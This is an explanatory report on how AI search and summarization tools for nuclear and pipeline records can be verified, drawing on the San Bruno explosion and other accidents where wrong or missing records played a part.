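# Verifying AI tools that search, summarize and update safety-critical infrastructure records

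## What infrastructure records are and what AI tools do with them

Infrastructure records are the documents and databases that the operator of a pipeline, power plant, mine or water system uses to track what it built, how it tested the work and what it has changed since. Much of the equipment is hidden, such as gas mains under streets and reactor pipework behind concrete. An engineer who wants to know how thick the steel is will normally look it up, because digging or cutting costs far more. Decisions about pressure limits, repairs and inspections then depend on what the engineer finds.

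Since 2024, some operators have used AI tools for part of this work. The tools search old records, summarize the results and, in some plans, help write new records. Verifying such a tool means checking every step: the scan, the search, the wording of the answer, the review by a person, the match with the physical equipment, and any later change to the records.

### Source documents, derived databases and the system of record

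An operator keeps records throughout an asset's life. Designers produce drawings, calculations and specifications. The steel mill supplies a mill certificate, which lists the strength, chemistry and dimensions of a batch of pipe or plate. Construction crews provide as-built drawings, which show what they installed and may differ from the design. Testers provide pressure test charts, on which a pen traced the pipe's pressure during the test. After start-up, the operator adds work orders, inspection results, engineering evaluations, operating procedures, letters to and from the regulator, and reports of past failures and near misses, which the nuclear industry calls operating experience.

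Nellis (2024), in *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*, reported that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant holds about 9,000 procedures and 9 million documents, many of them scans of paper or microfiche (film that holds miniature images of pages). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* puts the same plant's records at about 2 billion pages. That would be more than 200 pages per document, so the two figures may not count the same things. No one has read all of the records, and they are poorly labelled. "It's not like they went and labeled what all this data was," Trey Lauderdale, whose company sells the plant its search tool, told Nellis.

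A source document is the original evidence of a fact about an asset, such as a test chart, mill certificate or as-built drawing. A derived database is one that people or programs filled from source documents or other databases. A utility's geographic information system (GIS), a map database of its assets' locations and properties, is usually a derived database. For example, someone may have read a pipe's wall thickness off a drawing and typed it in. If they couldn't find a drawing, they may have entered an assumed value, such as the usual thickness for pipe of that diameter and decade. Unless the database has a field that marks the difference, assumed and documented values look the same.

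The system of record is the store that an organisation treats as authoritative when records disagree. Choosing it is a procedural decision and does not make its values true. For example, a utility can name its GIS as the system of record even if every value in it came from another source.

Wall thickness shows what a wrong value can do. US rules set a maximum allowable operating pressure (MAOP) for each segment of a gas pipeline, the highest pressure at which the operator may run it. One of the limits that go into it is the design pressure of steel pipe:

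P = (2 × S × t ÷ D) × F × E × T

Here S is the yield strength of the steel, t the wall thickness, D the outside diameter, F a safety factor that falls as more people live nearby, E a factor for the type of seam, and T a factor for temperature. For 24-inch pipe with a yield strength of 42,000 pounds per square inch (psi), F of 0.5, and E and T of 1, a 0.375-inch wall gives a limit of 656 psi and a 0.250-inch wall gives 438 psi. If an operator's database listed the thinner wall as 0.375 inch, the operator would compute a limit 50 percent too high, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

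### One question, from microfiche to answer

Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool for the wall thickness of segment 114 on a pipeline built in 1956. The as-built drawing, on microfiche, shows 24-inch pipe with a 0.375-inch wall, but a 1988 work order shows that a crew replaced 40 feet of the segment with pipe that had a 0.250-inch wall. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that a search step has fetched.

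Most of the work happens before anyone enters a query. The operator scans the microfiche, which produces an image that can't be searched as text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then matches the shapes in the image to characters. It can misread a faint 3 as an 8 or miss a decimal point hidden by a speck of dirt.

Software next splits the text into passages, because the later models accept only a limited length of text at once. This can separate a number from its label. If the drawing's title block, with the line and segment numbers, lands in one passage and the table of pipe sizes in another, the passage containing "0.375" no longer shows which pipe that size belongs to. Longer passages reduce this risk. Richard Klafter, head of engineering at Lauderdale's company Atomic Canyon, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that a model able to handle longer passages cuts the amount of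 data to index by about half and lets the system run twice as fast.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Training adjusts the model until passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so that "pipe wall 3/8 in." lands near "thickness of the steel" although the two share no words. When the engineer's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector p of every stored passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

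similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

A score near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top few, perhaps ten, and the rest play no part in the answer. Similarity scores also distinguish poorly between part numbers. A passage about segment 141 can score nearly as high as one about segment 114, so many systems add a keyword search.

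The language model now receives the question, the surviving passages and an instruction to answer from them. It generates a sentence such as "The wall thickness is 0.375 inch", usually with a citation. RADIANT-LLM, a research tool for nuclear engineers, gives the source's name and page number, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). A page number makes checking quick, but the cited page may exist and be about the right pipe without containing the value in the answer. The engineer can find this out only by opening the page.

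The last steps depend on the earlier ones. As Klafter put it, "The wrong content causes LLMs to hallucinate." (An LLM is a large language model, and to hallucinate is to generate false statements that look plausible.) An incomplete search can also produce a wrong answer even when the model invents nothing. If the search in the example finds the 1956 drawing but misses the 1988 work order, the model reports 0.375 inch and cites the drawing accurately, but that figure is wrong for 40 feet of the segment.

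That answer is faithful but incorrect. An answer is faithful if the documents given to the model support every claim in it, and correct if it is true of the physical asset. An answer can also be correct but unfaithful. For example, a model that found nothing useful might guess 0.250 inch and happen to be right about the replaced section. A reviewer who compares answers only with their cited passages will accept the first answer and reject the second. This comparison is worth doing, since an unsupported answer gives the engineer nothing to rely on, but it doesn't check whether the records match the physical asset.

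### Searching, summarizing and updating

Someone verifying a tool of this kind has four things to find out.

- Did the search find the right document, and all the other documents that bear on the question?
- Does the answer follow those documents?
- Are the documents true of the asset as it stands today?
- If a record changed as a result, did someone with the authority to approve the change do so?

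How much each of them matters depends on the job the operator gives the tool. When a tool only searches, it returns a list of documents for a person to read. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*, Lauderdale argues that this use carries little risk because, if the AI fails to find something, the worker can "just fall back to the previous way they would search". That works only if the worker notices the failure, as when the search comes back empty. If the search returns nine relevant work orders and misses the tenth, it looks successful, and the worker has no obvious reason to search again the old way.

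A summary is new text that people may read instead of the record itself. Neutron, Atomic Canyon's tool, generates short summaries while users search. The Markup notes that these could be wrong but would leave the wording of the underlying documents unchanged. That protects only people who go on to read the document. If a summary drops the exception from "0.375 inch except between stations 12 and 14", it misleads anyone who reads only the summary.

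AI tools can also update records, for example by filling blanks in a GIS from scanned drawings or drafting a revised procedure for an engineer to sign. Unlike an error in a search result or summary, an error in an update stays in the system of record, where the next person who looks up the segment will find it and the next AI search can cite it. To undo the damage, the operator needs provenance, the recorded chain from a value back to its source document and to every person or program that changed it.

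Summarizing and updating records can overlap, because much of a plant's paperwork is itself a record. Jordan Tyman, who directs the AI project at Diablo Canyon, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the next step after search was to use the tool in developing procedures, training and assessments. If an AI tool drafts a procedure and an engineer approves it, any mistakes the engineer misses enter the plant's records through the normal approval process. Tamara Kneese of the nonprofit Data & Society told The Markup that a narrow document search could help with efficiency, but she doubted that a plant would introduce generative AI for one task and stop there.

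### Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast, was the first US nuclear plant to get one of these tools. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010, which the company's records had described wrongly. PG&E had planned to close Diablo Canyon, but the state reversed course in 2022, and the company then had to prepare a licence renewal application of about 3,000 pages. In November 2024 PG&E announced a deal for Neutron Enterprise, the version of Atomic Canyon's software that runs inside a customer's own network.

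Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, estimated that staff "probably" spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, which is the working time of seven or eight people. Her colleague Erin Bowe told Oak Ridge National Laboratory about an investigation into a single valve that took 181 working days. She wanted a tool that would return the part's entire history when someone typed "find valve X". Such a tool would need complete recall, where recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, whereas most users of a web search are happy with one good result.

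PG&E introduced the tool in stages. It installed eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant to keep internal documents on site. The first users searched only public material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. The next stage added the plant's own instructions and reports, with OCR to bring more of the scans into the index and RAG to allow freer questions. Zawalick said the tool was a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Regular use began in August 2025, according to a PG&E representative cited in KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

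The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee first learned of the deal from the press. After two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, it called the use of AI positive and raised no safety concerns. Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the committee, saw a demonstration of Neutron in December 2025. He reported to the committee in February 2026 that people at the plant still make the decisions and validate what the tool returns, but advised it to review PG&E's plans often because the technology could come to affect safety. An engineer can check an answer against the page it cites, but can't easily tell whether the search missed a relevant page without repeating it by the old method, which would take the hours the tool was meant to save.

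### From one plant to most of the fleet

Atomic Canyon's second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), serves the whole industry and draws mainly on shared material, whereas Neutron works with one plant's own files. Austin (2026) described how the project is organized in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a slide presentation for an NRC symposium in March 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, sponsors the project, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the trade association, and the operator Constellation Energy contribute technical work. The oversight committee also includes PG&E, Southern, NextEra and Ontario Power Generation. The slides show a RAG design, and a note on the first slide labels every screenshot "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT".

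Atomic Canyon and the industry groups opened NIVA to the fleet in August 2026, after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes its two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and EPRI reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches for past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and answers follow-up questions about the results. Constellation, which has 21 reactors at 12 plants, was among the early users. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, commercial plants that belong to the industry groups can use NIVA, and Atomic Canyon hopes this will lead to more contracts for individual plants, like the one at Diablo Canyon.

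A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is behind schedule. Austin's timetable had it in the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot due before the end of the year. Nuclear Engineering International expects it to guide engineers step by step through equipment problems and suggest possible points of failure, with a citation for each suggestion. A diagnosis will be harder to check than a thickness value because it combines several records with an inference that none of them contains, so the conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is correct.

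Nuclearn competes with Atomic Canyon. Brad Fox and Jerrold Vincent founded it out of frustration with inefficiency in the industry, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*. Its software helps plants search large stores of data, file government paperwork faster and find out how someone solved a similar problem before. Vincent calls it "ChatGPT for nuclear". Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum passage reporting that nearly the entire fleet of 94 US reactors had received an offer of AI tools that year and that most had accepted. IEEE Spectrum added that humans supervise the Nuclearn and NIVA models, which are kept away from plant operations. Nuclearn says it has more than 65 US partners, but they include NuScale, which is still developing its small reactors, so the figure can't be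 converted into a share of the 94. A plant's acceptance of a tool also doesn't show how many of its engineers use it, or for what.

Southern Nuclear instead let employees build their own tools with Microsoft's Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports thousands of documented uses across the company's plants, in maintenance, operations, safety and performance review. These tools are harder to verify than a single tool like Neutron, which can go through one set of tests before its release. A verifier first has to list the employee-built agents and then decide which ones use safety records.

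At Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, engineers use a document assistant called DANI2 to ask questions of thousands of documents, for example to find good practice for safety cases (the written arguments that a facility is safe). PA Consulting, which built DANI2 in three months, claims that investigative work that once took up to a year now takes minutes. DANI2 also declines questions outside its purpose. This keeps it on its subject but does not affect whether its answers are right. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), the report of an independent review, looks at AI across the British electricity system. The government published it in September 2026. Its recommendations concern planning and operation more than old documents. They include faster deployment of proven AI and clear governance as systems gain autonomy, when an error in the underlying records would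 do the most harm.

### What the vendors have published about accuracy

Most published numbers concern speed. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* reports that PG&E expected Neutron to cut search times "from hours to seconds". That may well be accurate for the search itself, but it doesn't include the time an engineer then spends confirming the result.

The main accuracy figure comes from the vendor, Atomic Canyon, and covers only retrieval. In September 2024 the company reported that FERMI, the family of embedding models behind both Neutron and NIVA, placed the correct result in the top ten about 98% of the time on the company's own test. Atomic Canyon trained FERMI on about 53 million pages of NRC documents, using the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, after commercial models had struggled with nuclear jargon. The trials of those commercial models date from 2024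 or before, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since, so the trials are weak evidence about which kind of model a plant should choose now.

Nuclear Engineering International writes that field-testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear acronyms and jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but it gives no data. The passage is about FERMI, which does not write answers. Klafter himself distinguishes embedding models, which retrieve content, from language models, which generate it. Good retrieval removes one cause of hallucination, but a high retrieval score does not show how often the language model departs from good passages, so that has to be measured separately.

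Neither World Nuclear News nor Axios reports an error rate from NIVA's six-month pilot, and Austin lists milestones without test results. The industry had no common benchmark when the pilot was being planned. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) described this gap in September 2025, when Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory set out to develop a public benchmark within six months for RAG systems and language models in nuclear work. They planned to test systems on public nuclear documents, so a plant's own microfiche, with its faded type and handwritten corrections, would need a separate test.

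## How wrong pipeline records contributed to the San Bruno explosion

PG&E's gas pipeline records contained serious errors decades before anyone used AI to search such records. One error came to light after 9 September 2010, when Line 132, a 30-inch gas transmission pipeline, burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, examined the wreckage and the company's files. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged another 70, according to NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The rupture left a crater 72 feet long and threw out a 28-foot piece of pipe weighing about 3,000 pounds, and PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

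The NTSB named two probable causes. The first was poor quality control in 1956, which let PG&E install a badly welded section of pipe with a visible flaw in its seam. The flaw grew over the years until the pipe burst when poorly planned electrical work at the company's Milpitas Terminal raised the pressure. The second was PG&E's inadequate integrity management program, whose inspections and risk rankings should have led the company to find and remove the section. The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention records, but an integrity program for buried pipe relies mainly on them.

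### The pipe in the records and the pipe in the ground

PG&E first told the NTSB that the failed pipe was seamless, a description it took from its GIS. A mill makes seamless pipe by piercing a solid piece of steel, so it has no weld along its length. It makes seam-welded pipe by bending a plate into a tube and welding the edges together, and a bad weld there can split the pipe open. The staff of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, later called the engineer Margaret Felts as a witness on the company's records. Felts observed in *Revised Report and Testimony of Margaret Felts* (2012) that anyone looking at the wreckage could see that the pipe had split along a seam.

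In January 2011 the NTSB found that PG&E's as-built drawings and alignment sheets (drawings of the route with the pipe's properties marked along it) showed seamless pipe, the same error as in the GIS. They listed the pipe's grade as X42, which has a yield strength of at least 42,000 psi, and its wall thickness as 0.375 inch. CPUC (2011) quoted the finding in the order that opened its case on the company's records. The pipe was actually seam-welded, and part of it consisted of short pieces called pups. In its final report, the NTSB counted six pups and concluded that five did not meet the quality and welding standards of 1956. The fracture began in a pup whose lengthwise seam was only partly welded.

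Tracing the GIS entry of "seamless" back to an as-built drawing would therefore have seemed to confirm it. An AI answer that cited the drawing would have matched its source but still been wrong. Felts notes that no manufacturer ever made seamless pipe 30 inches in diameter, so a rule that flagged impossible combinations of values could have caught the entry without excavation. The rule would not have shown what pipe was actually in the ground, but it would have given an engineer a reason to find out.

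### From the job file to the GIS

PG&E kept the papers from each construction project in a job file. The 1956 project moved part of Line 132 and installed Segment 180, which later ruptured. Felts found only two drawings in its job file. The drawings gave no construction details, and the file had no papers on the pipe used or on any inspection or test. After the accident, PG&E spent months tracing where the pipe had come from. Most of it had been salvaged from other lines and reconditioned. The company's summary gives no wall thickness or yield strength for one batch of 81 feet. PG&E never identified the source of the piece that failed.

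A second set of records might have filled some of the gaps. From 1969, a PG&E instruction required staff to keep a history file for each high-stress pipeline and update it for as long as the line was in service. Each file was to include the line's installation dates, design data, pressure limit, leaks and most recent strength test. In October 1987, a memo told departments to discard the instruction. PG&E did not produce any history files, and told the CPUC's staff that it believed the instruction had lapsed in the early 1990s, when the company began moving to a GIS.

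PG&E employees first copied values from paper records to pipeline survey sheets, which summarized each line segment by segment, and the company then transferred the data from the sheets to the GIS. The first version of the GIS went into use in May 1998, and the system replaced most of the paper records. PG&E could not find any procedure or other document showing quality checks on either transfer, and said that so many years later it was hard to identify what checks there might have been. The missing documents don't prove that nobody checked, but any checks that were done failed to catch an entry for a type of pipe that had never existed.

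Felts asked how many miles of pipeline had at least one assumed or unknown value in the GIS and the survey sheets. PG&E answered about 5,324 miles, its entire transmission system. An engineer therefore could not assume that the record for any part of the system was complete. The figure doesn't measure how many values were wrong. It includes any segment with even one blank field, and a missing coating type matters less than a missing seam type.

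### The pressure test of 1961

For Segment 180, the GIS listed a pressure test with gas in 1961. PG&E found no test chart or report to support the entry. It believed the information came from a report it had sent to the CPUC in 1968, which mentioned such a test. But Felts points out that the same report says the pipe at that location was installed in 1948, although PG&E laid Segment 180 in 1956. Felts concludes that PG&E had apparently misplaced its records of the 1956 project by 1968.

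The surviving records don't show whether the test took place and its chart was lost, the entry belonged to other pipe, or there was no test. This matters because the NTSB concluded that a pressure test would probably have detected the defects. An unsupported entry such as "Gas, 1961" can do more harm here than a blank, because it looks like the result of a completed search and a reader may not realize there is still something to look for.

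A reviewer checking an AI answer based on this entry would have to ask for the chart itself, because a later report may only repeat the date, as the 1968 report did.

### The design pressure, with recorded and unknown properties

The design-pressure formula shows how much the recorded properties mattered. For 30-inch pipe with a yield strength of 42,000 psi and a 0.375-inch wall, take F as 0.5, the federal factor for a built-up area such as this one, and E and T as 1:

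P = (2 × 42,000 × 0.375 ÷ 30) × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 525 psi

An engineer who calculated the pipe's allowable pressure from the GIS would have got 525 psi, a margin of 125 psi over the 400 psi limit PG&E set for the line.

Now suppose that the engineer had recognized the pipe as being of unknown origin. If nobody has documented or tested the strength of the steel, federal rules assign it a yield strength of 24,000 psi. If the type of seam is unknown and the pipe is more than 4 inches in diameter, E can be no higher than 0.8. The rules provide no default for wall thickness, which the operator has to measure. Assuming that the measurement came to 0.375 inch, the result is:

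P = (2 × 24,000 × 0.375 ÷ 30) × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 240 psi

The pipe is the same, but its design pressure falls by more than half because the operator can show less about it.

Internal pressure creates a stress around the pipe's circumference equal to P × D ÷ 2t. At 400 psi this stress is 16,000 psi, which is 38 percent of the recorded yield strength but 67 percent of the default. Neither percentage describes the pup that failed, because the formula applies only to pipe with a seam fully welded at the mill. If a weld filled only half the wall's thickness, for example, the average stress across it would be about 32,000 psi, and higher still at the tip of a crack.

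Line 132's actual pressure limit came from its past operating pressure, not from this formula. A grandfather clause let operators keep running older lines at the highest pressure the lines had experienced in the five years before July 1970, without the pressure test that new lines needed. Correcting "seamless" in the GIS would therefore not have lowered the limit automatically, but it could have led someone to question whether the old pressure was safe for pipe of unknown strength. After the accident, the NTSB recommended abolishing the clause and testing every gas transmission line built before 1970.

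### 390 or 400 psi

A limit based on past pressure needs a reliable record of that pressure, and PG&E's records conflicted. A 1965 company document listed the limit for Line 132 as 400 psi. In an internal letter in August 1978, PG&E lowered it to 390 psi between mile posts 35.84 and 46.59, a stretch that includes Segment 180, citing pressure readings from 23 February 1968. The company entered 390 psi in a handwritten log and on its official list of pressure limits, and kept that figure for 25 years.

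PG&E gave the CPUC's staff two versions of the log. One shows 390 psi. On the other, someone has crossed out 390, written "400 psi" and added a note dated 10 December 2003 that refers to Milpitas Terminal records for two days in October 1968. The official list later went through numerous minor revisions. Revision 15.4 changed the value to 400 psi, but PG&E did not keep that revision. By the company's own numbering, 38 intermediate revisions are missing, so the surviving ones show only the values before and after the gap.

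PG&E said the line had always had a limit of 400 psi. According to the company, its San Jose staff had pressure records from 1965 to 1970 that supported this figure, but in the mid-1970s San Francisco staff wrongly identified 390 psi as the highest pressure. By this account, the 2003 edit corrected a clerical mistake.

Felts did not accept this explanation. The 1978 letter had divided the line in two, with 400 psi for about the first 35 miles and 390 psi for the rest. A 1983 certification covered only the first part, which suggests that the division was deliberate, and the explanation does not account for it. Felts also questioned the authenticity of a record of the 400 psi peak, and the copy of the October 1968 pressure log attached to the 1983 certification is unsigned. Gas also loses pressure to friction as it flows, so a reading of 400 psi at Milpitas does not by itself show that the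 pressure reached 400 psi in the pipe some 38 miles away.

Felts's case also has a gap, because nobody produced the records that would explain why PG&E chose 390 psi in 1978. PG&E handled the figure poorly either way. If 390 psi was right, the company's 2003 edit raised the limit on a line through a residential area without filing a request with the CPUC. If 400 psi was right, the records that engineers and operators used every day had shown the wrong limit for 25 years. Felts found no sign that anyone validated the limit before changing it.

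Later operating data were also an incomplete record of how PG&E had run the line. When the company moved its pressure records to a new server in 2004, the backup tape for 1999 turned out to contain no pressure data, so it lost that year's history for every pipeline it owned.

The NTSB did not include the 10 psi discrepancy in its statement of probable cause, and there is no good reason to treat it as the cause of the rupture. The discrepancy matters more as a test case for a search tool, which would have to find both versions of the log, detect that they differ and report the difference in its answer.

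### How far the records were a cause

The explosion began with a bad weld, and the flaw was visible, so an inspector who looked at the pup in 1956 could have rejected it without any records. Felts nevertheless argues that proper records of buying, salvaging and reusing pipe would have kept PG&E from choosing the piece, and that the explosion "may have been prevented". That is plausible, but it depends on someone in 1956 reading the records more carefully than they looked at the pipe.

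The records mattered more in the 54 years that followed. NTSB chair Deborah Hersman, quoted in the CPUC's order, said that decisions about inspections, operating pressures and risk had rested on "facts that were just plain wrong". PG&E ranked its pipe segments for repair or replacement using a risk model that the engineering company Bechtel began building for it in the 1980s. The model gave each segment points for its properties and history, and the segments with the most points ranked highest. The data had gaps from the start, and in 1985 PG&E asked its divisions to fill blank fields from the memory of employees, including retired ones. A revision of the analysis in the 1990s left out every segment with incomplete data and all pipe installed after 1940. Segment 180 was installed in 1956, so its date alone was enough to exclude it.

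By the time of Felts's testimony, PG&E's model assigned 45 of its 100 points to damage by third parties such as excavation crews, 25 to external corrosion, 20 to ground movement and 10 to design and materials. Seam design counted for only 3 points, so a correct seam entry would have raised Segment 180's score very little. This weakens the case that better data alone would have prevented the rupture. Felts suspects that PG&E may have changed the weights partly because it lacked the historical data. If so, the missing records affected the model's design as well as its results.

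A correct entry could also have given PG&E an obvious reason to inspect Segment 180. Under federal rules, an operator that identifies a threat from seam defects must treat the segment as high-risk if its pressure rises above the maximum of the previous five years. Because the records listed Segment 180 as seamless, they did not indicate a possible seam threat. It is impossible to know whether the correct entry would have led PG&E to inspect the segment in time.

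Poor records also hampered the work on the day of the accident. PG&E required a detailed plan for the electrical job at Milpitas, but the application was largely incomplete and gave the supervisor's name as "TBA". When the controllers lost their programming and the pressure rose, the technician's laptop had software for a different model, and the backup that company policy required was not on site. The control room's diagram of the terminal lacked a bypass line, and PG&E later added 14 valves to the diagram. The terminal's operating manual may have dated from 1991. PG&E replied that staff could get the current manual from the company intranet, but that would have been less help in an emergency than in normal work.

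The evidence indicates that bad welding and inspection put a dangerous piece of pipe in the ground, and that wrong records made it harder for PG&E to realize it was there. A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect whatever the records showed.

### The search for missing records

In January 2011 the NTSB urged PG&E to search for all documents relevant to the pressure limits of its lines in populated areas. The records had to be "traceable, verifiable, and complete", the phrase US pipeline regulation now uses for records that justify a pressure limit. If PG&E could not find such records, it was to test the pipe with water under pressure. The company later said it had tested more than 160 miles of pipe similar to the line in San Bruno and was building a master index of its job files.

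By September 2011 PG&E had scanned, viewed and catalogued more than 2.2 million job-file documents. Felts objected that the database stored millions of pages as unsearchable images, which had to be opened one at a time to find a detail, and called the job files "essentially lost" in it. That is a little strong, since the documents had been catalogued, but the catalogue was a poor guide to their contents. CPUC staff found most of the records they identified by randomly checking pages outside the category that PG&E was using to compile its list of pipeline features. The records they found included documents showing that PG&E had salvaged and reused pipe from Line 132 after a 1948 inspection recorded bad welds. Nobody could establish where that pipe had ended up.

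OCR and a modern search tool would help with this kind of archive, but they can't find a chart for the 1961 test if the chart no longer exists. More documents can also mean more outdated ones. For example, Felts's own testimony exists in two versions. The first, which CPUC (2012) has in its files, reports 728 leaks on Line 132 between 1964 and 1988. The revised version, dated four days later, reports 13, with a documented cause for only one. The two texts are nearly identical apart from such corrections, so a search could easily return the wrong one.

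### PG&E's defence and the commission's penalty

PG&E argued that the federal integrity rules, which took effect in 2004, required it to combine historical data in ways its record systems were not designed for. Felts answered that the rules required much the same data as the company's own risk model had since 1984, and that earlier regulations had already required operators to keep many of these records. The second point is stronger, because an operator can hardly blame a new rule for the loss of documents it was already required to keep. PG&E acknowledged that some records had been lost or destroyed, particularly around office moves in the 1980s and 1990s, and that it could not determine which.

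PG&E also told the CPUC's staff that the master job file was its file of record, so in principle engineers could go back to the original papers if the GIS was wrong. But the job file for Segment 180 had almost nothing in it, and when the NTSB asked what kind of pipe had exploded, PG&E answered from the GIS. Companies therefore need to check the database people actually consult as well as the official system of record.

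The CPUC opened its case on the records in February 2011 and held hearings in 2012 and 2013. In the draft decision sent to the commissioners in March 2015, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Allegations of Violations*, Yip-Kikugawa (2015) found 33 violations, including failing to keep records that would allow safe operation and giving the commission's staff incorrect and misleading answers. Many of the violations had continued for years, and together they totaled 350,189 days.

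The commissioners decided the penalty together with two related cases, one about the explosion and one about how PG&E classified pipelines in populated areas. Picker (2015), the proposal by the commission's president, counted 2,425 violations across the three cases and recommended $1.6 billion in penalties and remedies. It found that PG&E had lost records of deficient materials and pipeline locations, and in some instances knew they were missing. The commission approved the proposal unanimously on 9 April 2015, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PG&E Fined a Record $1.6 Billion by California PUC* (2015). PG&E identified the adopted penalty decision as D.15-04-024 in a later filing.

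The penalty included $850 million for safety improvements to the gas system, $400 million for customer refunds, a $300 million fine paid to the state, and about $50 million for more than 75 specific remedies. PG&E's shareholders had to pay all of it. The penalty covered three cases, so it doesn't show how much PG&E was penalized for the bad records alone. The recordkeeping case accounted for about 2 percent of the total days in violation, but the number of days is a poor measure of how serious each violation was.

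Other California gas companies had the same problem as PG&E. CPUC's *2015 Annual Report* describes a separate investigation into the local distribution networks of the state's gas utilities. The investigation found inaccurate maps and incomplete records, and concluded that the utilities' failure to follow their own required procedures had contributed to many incidents affecting public safety.

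## Other accidents and the record failures behind them

San Bruno's records described a pipe incorrectly. Records can also leave out a critical part or lag years behind the real layout, and two related documents can be stored separately with nothing to connect them. Each of these failures contributed to at least one serious accident between 1988 and 2018. None of the operators had an AI search tool, but the investigations give enough detail to judge where one might have helped.

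### Pressure-sensing lines at Merrimack Valley

On 13 September 2018, a crew working for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing a cast-iron gas main in Lawrence with a plastic one. The main was part of a low-pressure network that supplied homes at about 0.5 psi. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas to that pressure from about 75 psi. Each station had a primary regulator and a backup, and each regulator had a sensing line, a small pipe that let it detect the pressure in the main. When that pressure fell, the regulator opened to let in more gas.

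At the Winthrop Avenue station, half a mile south of the crew, the sensing lines of both regulators still ran to the old iron main. When the crew shut off that main, its pressure dropped, so both regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the network still supplying homes. An employee later measured 2.5 psi at a nearby house, about five times the normal level. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to hospital, according to the NTSB.

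The crew had followed its work package, the drawings and step-by-step procedures for the job. The package did not mention sensing lines, and the company had not prepared a separate package for moving them to the new main.

The GIS did not show reviewers the sensing lines, but other records may have. After the accident NiSource, Columbia Gas's parent company, listed six kinds of record that could show where sensing lines ran. Four were at the Lawrence operations center, one was in a database, and one was a set of books that technicians carried in their vehicles. But a supervisor in the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the stations, told investigators that only the newest stations had drawings of the lines. His staff often didn't know where the lines were, so they couldn't help other crews locate them. NiSource's list shows where an engineer should have looked, but it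 doesn't prove that the Winthrop Avenue lines were in any of those records.

The same supervisor said employees kept old record books they "weren't supposed to have" and sometimes found them "more current than the new drawings". A search tool limited to approved documents would have left those books out.

Several people knew that the lines had to move. In October 2016 the construction leader sent the measurement and regulation department an e-mail that mentioned "eventually moving the static lines to the new outlet piping" (static line is another name for a sensing line). The recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. A contract inspector said that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the move in more detail later. The field engineer who planned the project recalled asking the department about sensing lines and getting the impression that he had nothing more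 to do. NiSource did not require anyone to document such conversations, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone wrote a work order.

A 2015 company notice warned that isolating a sensing line from its regulator could cause a catastrophic rise in pressure, and the field engineer had received training on it. However, the notice required staff to consult the measurement and regulation department only about digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and the work on the day of the accident was more than 2,000 feet away.

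Columbia Gas reviewed the project for construction problems in 2016 and 2017, but nobody from the measurement and regulation department, which looked after the pressure regulators, signed the review form. The form required signatures from engineering and construction but made that department's signature optional. The engineering managers who approved the package told investigators that they did not check every step. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management for the accident and listed the network's inadequate protection against excess pressure as a contributing factor. Better pressure protection could have prevented the disaster even with the same incomplete package. The NTSB also recommended that 31 states start requiring a licensed engineer's seal on such plans.

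### An old gas line in Firestone

A house in Firestone, Colorado, exploded on 17 April 2017, killing the homeowner and a plumber who were replacing a water heater in the basement. State regulators found that the gas came from a severed 1-inch line that people had believed was out of service but that was connected to a nearby well with a valve turned on (Insurance Journal, 2017). The gas had no added odor, according to a fire official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2017), so the people in the house were less likely to notice it.

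The NTSB concluded that someone had most likely cut the line in 2015 during construction of the same house. In its statement of probable cause, which KUNC quoted, the NTSB also said that Patina Oil and Gas had not abandoned the line. In the pipeline industry, abandoning a line means permanently disconnecting and sealing it, not just ceasing to use it.

Local authorities had approved homes on and beside the old gas field without "complete documentation from the operator", Anadarko Petroleum, on the location and status of its pipelines. The NTSB listed this as a contributing factor, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. Builders and officials needed to know both the location and the status. A map that showed exactly where the line ran could still have been dangerous if it marked the line as out of service, because a builder who believed that might have seen little harm in cutting it.

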